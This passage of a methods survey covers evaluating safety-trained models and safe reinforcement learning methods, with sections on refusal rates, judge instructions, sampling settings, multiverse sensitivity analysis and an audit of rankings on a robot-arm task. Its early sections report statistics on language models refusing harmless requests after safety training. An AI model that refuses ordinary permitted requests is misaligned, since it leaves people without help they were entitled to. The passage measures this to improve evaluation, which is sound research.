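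STL does better than DCR, the leading method, on answer quality, which is the percentage of comparisons with STL in which GPT-4o-mini preferred the method's answer. DCR answers more harmless requests than SCANS on OR-Bench but fewer on OKTest, so their order depends on the prompt set. Lu and colleagues detected refusals by looking for certain phrases. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, a detector of this kind missed most of the softer refusals, so some of the requests counted as answered may have been politely refused.

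Safety training can increase or reduce unnecessary refusals. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO raised the share of safe answers from 96% to 97% on one prompt set and from 86% to 94% on another. But it lowered the share of harmless requests answered on XSTest, a set of requests with alarming words, from 92% to 81%. A model trained on data selected in a different way reached 100% safety but answered as few as 52% of the harmless requests. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), by contrast, DPO training in Hausa cut refusals of harmless requests from 40.5% to 11.0%. The models still refused every harmful request, though the language of their refusals got worse.

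Combining the two measures in one score again requires a weight. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives 0.7 to answering harmless XSTest requests and 0.3 to refusing harmful ones. With those weights, a model that answers every request, however harmful, scores 0.7, while one that refuses every harmful request and answers half of the harmless ones scores 0.65. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this problem. People judged that CS-RLHF correctly answered 225 of the 250 harmless requests and refused 191 of the 200 harmful ones, compared with 221 and 179 for Safe RLHF. On this test, then, CS-RLHF's extra safety did not come from refusing more harmless requests.

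### Temperature and the number of answers

A language model can respond differently to the same prompt each time. The temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words, and at 0 it picks the most likely word at each step. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often repeated attempts switched between refusing and complying. This flip rate averaged 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The paper recommends at least three answers per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions.

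With several answers per prompt, an evaluator can report either the average unsafe share or the share of prompts with at least one unsafe answer. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) treats the latter as the relevant risk when a system draws many answers. The two measures can disagree. Suppose model A always answers 10% of prompts unsafely and never fails on the rest, while model B has a 5% chance of an unsafe answer on every prompt. B has the lower average, 5% against 10%. With ten answers per prompt, however, A still gives an unsafe answer to 10% of prompts, while B gives at least one to

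$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

The average suits a service where each person asks once and harms add up, while the other measure suits a system that generates many answers to each request and could act on any of them.

### Safety scores and general capability

If safety scores mostly reflected general capability, a method could rank first because its developers started from a stronger model. The evidence is thin and mixed. When Lu and colleagues applied STL to two sizes of Qwen2.5, the larger model scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (71% against 59%), and gave more safe answers (95% against 72%). But Llama-3-8B gave 93% safe answers with an MMLU score of only 61%. In Kumar and colleagues' single-seed test on three sizes of Qwen3, larger models were less safe than smaller ones after standard DPO, while safety was roughly constant across sizes after Staged-Competence.

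Capability explains little of the difference between methods that start from the same model. The five methods in the Qwen2.5-7B table scored between 70% and 72% on MMLU but answered between 34% and 71% of OR-Bench requests. Staged-Competence was safer than standard DPO on all three of its main starting models but scored 0.9 to 3.0 points lower on MMLU.

Scores on tests that require a model to recognize a danger may depend more on capability. On one of the two test sets in *EmbodiSafety*, three large general-purpose models scored 53% to 62%, while a small model trained for the task scored 27%. But on the other set, the small model outscored two of the large ones.

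### An evaluation protocol

1. **Use a judge that played no part in training.** A method that trained against a cost model has had the chance to learn that model's mistakes. Publish the judge's exact instructions, and repeat the labeling with a few other wordings. If the order of two methods changes, leave them unranked.
2. **Have people check a sample from every method.** Take 100 answers that the judge called unsafe and 100 that it called safe, and hide the method and the judge's label from the reviewers. Then estimate the unsafe share from both groups. In the example of the judge that misread one style, the judge flagged 19.8% of A's answers, of which people would confirm about 45%. They would also find harm in about 1.2% of the rest. This gives 0.198 × 0.45 + 0.802 × 0.012, or about 10%, which is A's true rate. With samples of this size, the 5-point gap between A and B would be uncertain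 by about 3.5 points either way, enough to restore the correct order.
3. **Fix the prompt weights in advance.** Base them on the requests the model will receive, or state that the test is a stress test. Publish the results for each type of request so that readers can apply other weights.
4. **Report both error rates.** Give the unsafe share on harmful requests and the refused share on harmless ones, with a limit on each. Among methods that meet both limits, rank by helpfulness.
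5. **Match the sampling settings to the intended use.** Collect at least three answers per prompt at the temperature the deployed system will use. If the system generates several answers to each request, also report how often at least one is unsafe.
6. **Start every method from the same model.** Report a capability test such as MMLU alongside the safety results, so that readers can see what each method gave up.

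## Testing whether a ranking holds, and reporting it

Once an evaluator has a ranking, the next step is to find out whether other reasonable evaluation choices would have changed it. Some alternatives, such as a different pass mark or aggregation rule, only require recalculating from saved results, while others require more training runs.

### The procedure

Social scientists call this kind of check a multiverse analysis. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, describe four steps: list the decisions that could have gone differently, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove combinations that make no sense, and repeat the analysis with each remaining combination. They applied these steps to a study that had found more news coverage of China in countries that trade more with it. Six decisions gave 144 combinations. Every estimate pointed in the same direction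 as the original, but some of the uncertainty intervals included zero.

For a ranking of safety-constrained methods, the steps are:

1. Fix the main specification before the test runs. Write down the claim, the measure of harm, the threshold, the seeds, the tuning budget and the aggregation rule, and date the document. Pilot runs can inform these choices but should not count toward the result.
2. List the defensible alternatives and give a reason for each.
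3. Recompute the ranking under each alternative. Try every combination if this only takes a calculation. If it takes retraining, change one choice at a time.
4. Report how often each method leads, how far the rankings agree, and at what value of each choice the lead changes hands.

A reviewer can start at the second step, using the returns and costs in the paper.

The second step needs the most judgment. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) warns that all the specifications must measure the same quantity, or their results may differ because they address different questions. For example, if one bad episode would destroy a robot, mean cost cannot replace a measure of the worst episodes.

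Removing weak specifications from a multiverse analysis can change its conclusion. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025), a study of team size and disruptive research, cut its list from 320 specifications to 60 by arguing against the weaker ones. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) reexamined three well-known multiverse analyses, keeping only specifications that fit a defensible causal account. One finding of fragility survived, another came from specifications with no such justification, and a third was reversed.

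### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of methods is concordant if both rankings put the same one higher, and discordant if they disagree. With $n_c$ concordant pairs, $n_d$ discordant pairs and $n$ methods,

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose one specification ranks four methods A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Of the six pairs, four keep their order and two (A–B and C–D) change it, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

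Kendall's tau counts every pair of methods equally. If four methods rank A, B, C, D, swapping only A and B gives a tau of 0.67, and so does swapping only C and D, but only the first swap changes which method ranks first. An evaluator should therefore report the top-ranked method along with tau.

Tied pairs are neither concordant nor discordant, so with ties the formula above cannot reach 1 even for identical rankings. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, recommends a version called tau-b when ties are meaningful:

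$$\tau_b = \frac{n_c - n_d}{\sqrt{u_1 u_2}},$$

where $u_1$ is the number of pairs that the first ranking puts in a definite order, without a tie, and $u_2$ is the same count for the second ranking.

A tau value is easier to interpret as a number of reversed pairs. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of language models on financial tasks, ranks 13 models by the average of nine measures. It left out each measure in turn, and the lowest tau was 0.974. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, so a tau of 0.974 means one pair was reversed.

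Some reversals are too small to matter. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, calls a reversal practical only if the two agents are more than 0.5 percentage points apart under both specifications. Lowering one parameter of its depth score reversed the order of five of 120 pairs, and two of those reversals were practical. A safety comparison needs such a margin for cost as well as return, because a tiny difference in cost can disqualify a method.

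### A published example

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the scoring of a benchmark from outside safe learning. The benchmark gives 13 AI agents 97 data-analysis tasks, many of which require the agent to stop or change its plan when a check shows that the next analysis would be invalid. The score is the harmonic mean of four components, reduced if the agent misused statistical methods and set to zero if it used withheld data.

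They recomputed the ranking under 11 other formulas, and GPT-6-astra led under all of them. Ten formulas kept the same top three and moved no agent by more than two places. The eleventh, which scores only whether the agent took the right route through the analysis, replaced one of the top three and moved five agents by two or more places. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares rank positions instead of counting pairs. It was at least 0.98 for the ten formulas and 0.90 for the eleventh.

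This is good evidence that GPT-6-astra's lead does not depend on the scoring formula, but five of the alternative formulas could hardly have changed the ranking. Four only change how the penalty for misused methods enters the score, and the fifth removes the penalty. The penalty applied in only 19% of attempts and averaged 0.023.

Changing the task instructions moved one agent further in the ranking than any of the scoring formulas did. When the instructions said that a justified early stop counted as finishing the task, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from ninth to third by mean reward, though only 0.01 separated third from sixth. GPT-6-astra stayed first. A sensitivity test that varied only the scoring formula would have missed Claude Fable 5.1's rise.

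### An audit of Reacher Reach

The CRAX results on Reacher Reach, the robot-arm task, show how much a ranking can depend on small choices. Tomilin and colleagues report these returns and costs for the seven methods that take cost into account:

| Method | Level 1: return, cost | Level 2: return, cost | Level 3: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 149.4, 24.6 | 177.5, 24.6 | 125.4, 24.2 |
| CRPO | 109.9, 21.3 | 186.9, 23.0 | 140.0, 25.0 |
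| PPO-Sauté | 176.6, 6.2 | 104.2, 13.1 | 21.8, 11.6 |
| P3O | 98.6, 24.6 | 139.3, 24.7 | 47.5, 20.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100.2, 23.9 | 66.6, 24.9 | 18.5, 23.1 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 89.4, 23.4 | 129.9, 26.1 | 42.7, 23.6 |
| PPO-Cost | 82.6, 19.8 | 144.9, 51.4 | 78.6, 36.4 |

The audit crosses three pass marks with two aggregation rules. The pass marks are a cost of at most 24, below 25 (the CRAX rule) and at most 25. One aggregation rule counts the levels on which a method has the highest return among those that pass. The other adds up a method's returns, counting a level as zero if the method fails there. Each cell below gives total return, with levels won in brackets:

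| Method | At most 24 | Below 25 | At most 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 0 (0) | 452.3 (1) | 452.3 (0) |
| CRPO | 296.8 (1) | 296.8 (1) | 436.8 (2) |
| PPO-Sauté | 302.6 (1) | 302.6 (1) | 302.6 (1) |
| P3O | 47.5 (1) | 285.4 (0) | 285.4 (0) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 118.7 (0) | 185.3 (0) | 185.3 (0) |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 132.1 (0) | 132.1 (0) | 132.1 (0) |
| PPO-Cost | 82.6 (0) | 82.6 (0) | 82.6 (0) |

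Ranked by total return, PPO-Sauté comes first with a pass mark of 24, and FOCOPS comes first whether the pass mark is "below 25" or "at most 25". Ranked by levels won, CRPO, PPO-Sauté and P3O tie for first with a pass mark of 24. CRPO, PPO-Sauté and FOCOPS tie when the mark is "below 25", and CRPO alone comes first when it is "at most 25".

Across the six specifications, FOCOPS ranks first alone in two and ties for first in one. CRPO and PPO-Sauté each rank first alone in one and tie for first in two, and P3O ties for first in one. The other three methods never rank first, the only result here that holds under every specification.

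For total return, tau between the rankings at "at most 24" and "below 25" is 0.05, because 10 of the 21 pairs change order. Six of those changes come from FOCOPS moving from last to first. Between the two versions of the 25 limit, only CRPO and PPO-Sauté swap places, and tau is 0.90.

The rankings by levels won contain many ties. Between the "at most 24" and "below 25" rankings, six pairs are concordant and one is discordant. Each ranking has nine tied pairs, so tau-b is 5/12, or 0.42.

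FOCOPS drops to zero at 24 because it missed that pass mark by 0.2 to 0.6 on every level. It was trained with a threshold of 25 and, like the Lagrangian methods, tends to finish close to its target. The column for 24 therefore ranks only these already trained policies, and retraining for a limit of 24 could change the order.

Unless its unrounded cost was exactly 25, CRPO wins on Reacher Reach under the "at most 25" rule only because the table rounds costs to one decimal place. The table lists its Level 3 cost on that task as 25.0, but the CRAX summary counts CRPO as safe on only three of the eight Level 3 tasks, and its costs on three other tasks are well below 25. The unrounded cost on Reacher Reach must therefore have been between 25 and about 25.05.

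PPO-Sauté's lead over CRPO at 24 is weak for another reason. It is only 5.8 points and depends on a Level 1 return of 176.6, which fell to 24.8 in the three-seed rerun described earlier. With the rerun value, PPO-Sauté's total would be 150.8, about half of CRPO's. The rerun didn't include CRPO, so this doesn't establish that CRPO is better, but it is a good reason to leave the two unranked.

The pass marks at which the leader changes are more informative than the counts, because a reader with a different limit in mind can use them directly. By total return, PPO-Sauté leads at every pass mark from 6.2 to just under 24.6, and FOCOPS leads from 24.6 upward. By levels won, CRPO goes from sharing the lead to holding it alone at 25.0.

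### What published guidance covers

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running experiments, lists common errors such as using only three to five runs, leaving baselines untuned, discarding failed runs and choosing a hypothesis after seeing the results.

A case study shows how several of these matter together. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a comparison on HalfCheetah in which SAC had clearly beaten an older method, DDPG. They used 30 runs instead of the original five. SAC's average return was below the published figure until they added 10,000 random steps at the start of training, which appeared in some of the original code examples but not in the paper. Keeping only the best five of the 30 runs brought the results closest to the published ones, though this doesn't prove that the original study selected its runs.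 With better settings for DDPG and no random steps for either method, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better.

The guide is about reward, and its list of errors doesn't include any about cost thresholds. The recommendations of Agarwal and colleagues, described earlier, are likewise about how to summarize performance across runs and tasks. Anyone evaluating safety has to add the threshold, the violations, and the rule that combines return with cost.

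Linde and colleagues also want researchers to report combinations that crash or fail to converge, since papers usually leave these out. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied ten methods that learn from recorded data and have no safety constraints. They found that scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of the combinations of method and dataset. They recommend trying 25 to 50 configurations, but warn that on continuous-control tasks a search finds strong policies before the ranking of the methods settles.

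The advice differs on what to do when computing time is short. Patterson and colleagues say that researchers who can't run a sound experiment in the time they have should run a different one that fits. Linde and colleagues accept a small selection of alternatives if the researchers register it in advance. An evaluator can follow both by cutting alternatives that need retraining before cutting seeds.

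### What to publish

The following items let a reader check a safety ranking and repeat the audit with other choices:

| Item to publish | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The threshold, the reason for it, and the training target if that differs | Setting the limit where a favored method happens to pass |
| Return and cost on each task, in original units | An average that hides a violation on one task |
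| Return and cost of each training run | A mean that hides failed runs |
| Share of episodes, and of runs, above the limit | Many mild episodes making up for a few dangerous ones |
| Reference points for any normalized score | Old scores changing when someone adds a method |
| Tuning budget for each method, with the ranges searched and the selection rule | A carefully tuned new method beating a neglected baseline |
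| Aggregation rule, and the claim it supports | Choosing the rule that puts a favored method first |
| Sensitivity table, with the points at which the leader changes | A reader taking a fragile lead for a firm one |
| Logs, code and all settings | Undocumented steps and errors that nobody else can find |

For language models, the report should also include the judge's instructions, the prompt set and the share of harmless requests that each model refused.

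The CRAX paper provides several of these items, including returns and costs for each task, detailed settings and tuning results. These let an outsider audit Reacher Reach. But the results table contains only averages, so the outsider can't resample the runs to estimate how likely each method is to rank first, or count how many policies exceeded 25.

Releasing complete results is practical even for very large studies. Omi and colleagues trained more than 160,000 policies and published all of them, with the score and settings of each.

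### Rewriting a safety claim

Suppose a paper stated, "FOCOPS is the best safe method on Reacher Reach." The CRAX results support a narrower claim:

With CRAX's default settings, a training threshold of 25 and ten seeds per level, FOCOPS had the highest total return of seven constrained methods on the three levels of Reacher Reach (452.3, against 302.6 for PPO-Sauté). This total counts a method's return on a level as zero if its mean cost there was 25 or more. FOCOPS's mean cost was between 24.2 and 24.6 on the three levels, so PPO-Sauté ranks first instead if the cutoff is below 24.6. FOCOPS had the highest return among methods under the cutoff of 25 on only one level. The results table doesn't include intervals for cost or the share of episodes with a cost above 25.

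The longer version replaces "best" with a specific rule and "safe" with a measured cost and a limit, and it gives the pass mark at which the conclusion changes. The last sentence matters to anyone thinking of deploying one of these policies, because many episodes can have a cost above 25 even when the mean is 24.6.

### Whether many specifications invite cherry-picking

Authors can already search for a favorable specification without telling anyone, which weakens the objection that this procedure's long list of specifications gives them more results to choose from. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, call the equivalent practice in algorithmic fairness research "fairness hacking". In their study of predictions about public health coverage, evaluation choices alone could give the same model very different fairness scores.

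Omi and colleagues measured how easy it would be to search for a benchmark that favors a chosen method. From 57 continuous-control datasets, they drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes. A method other than the overall winner ranked first on both of their summary measures in 25% of the subsets with 10 datasets and 15% of those with 20. By searching these subsets, they found, for each of three methods, a benchmark of 10 to 12 datasets that ranked it first by a clear margin. If an author published only one of those benchmarks, it would look like an ordinary evaluation.

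Fixing the main specification in advance removes this freedom from the headline result, and publishing every alternative lets readers see how unusual that result is. But authors can still manipulate the list of alternatives. In the Reacher Reach audit, FOCOPS leads by total return at two of the three pass marks. Adding pass marks of 26 and 27 would make that four of five. Adding 22 and 23 instead would put PPO-Sauté ahead at three of five. The share of specifications in which a method ranks first is therefore not the probability that it is best, and it shouldn't be the main result. The lead changes at 24.6 whichever pass marks the authors list.

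Researchers disagree about whether to combine the specifications into a single conclusion. *IPMAN* (2026) notes that one influential version of multiverse analysis draws a joint statistical inference from all of them, which seems to conflict with the purpose of the original proposal. *IPMAN* also argues that current ways of presenting results make individual specifications hard to interpret, and mentions one political-science analysis with 3.6 billion of them. Nobody can justify that many individually, so a dozen alternatives with a reason for each are more useful for a safety ranking. If researchers publish the results of every run, a reviewer who thinks they left out an important alternative can add it.
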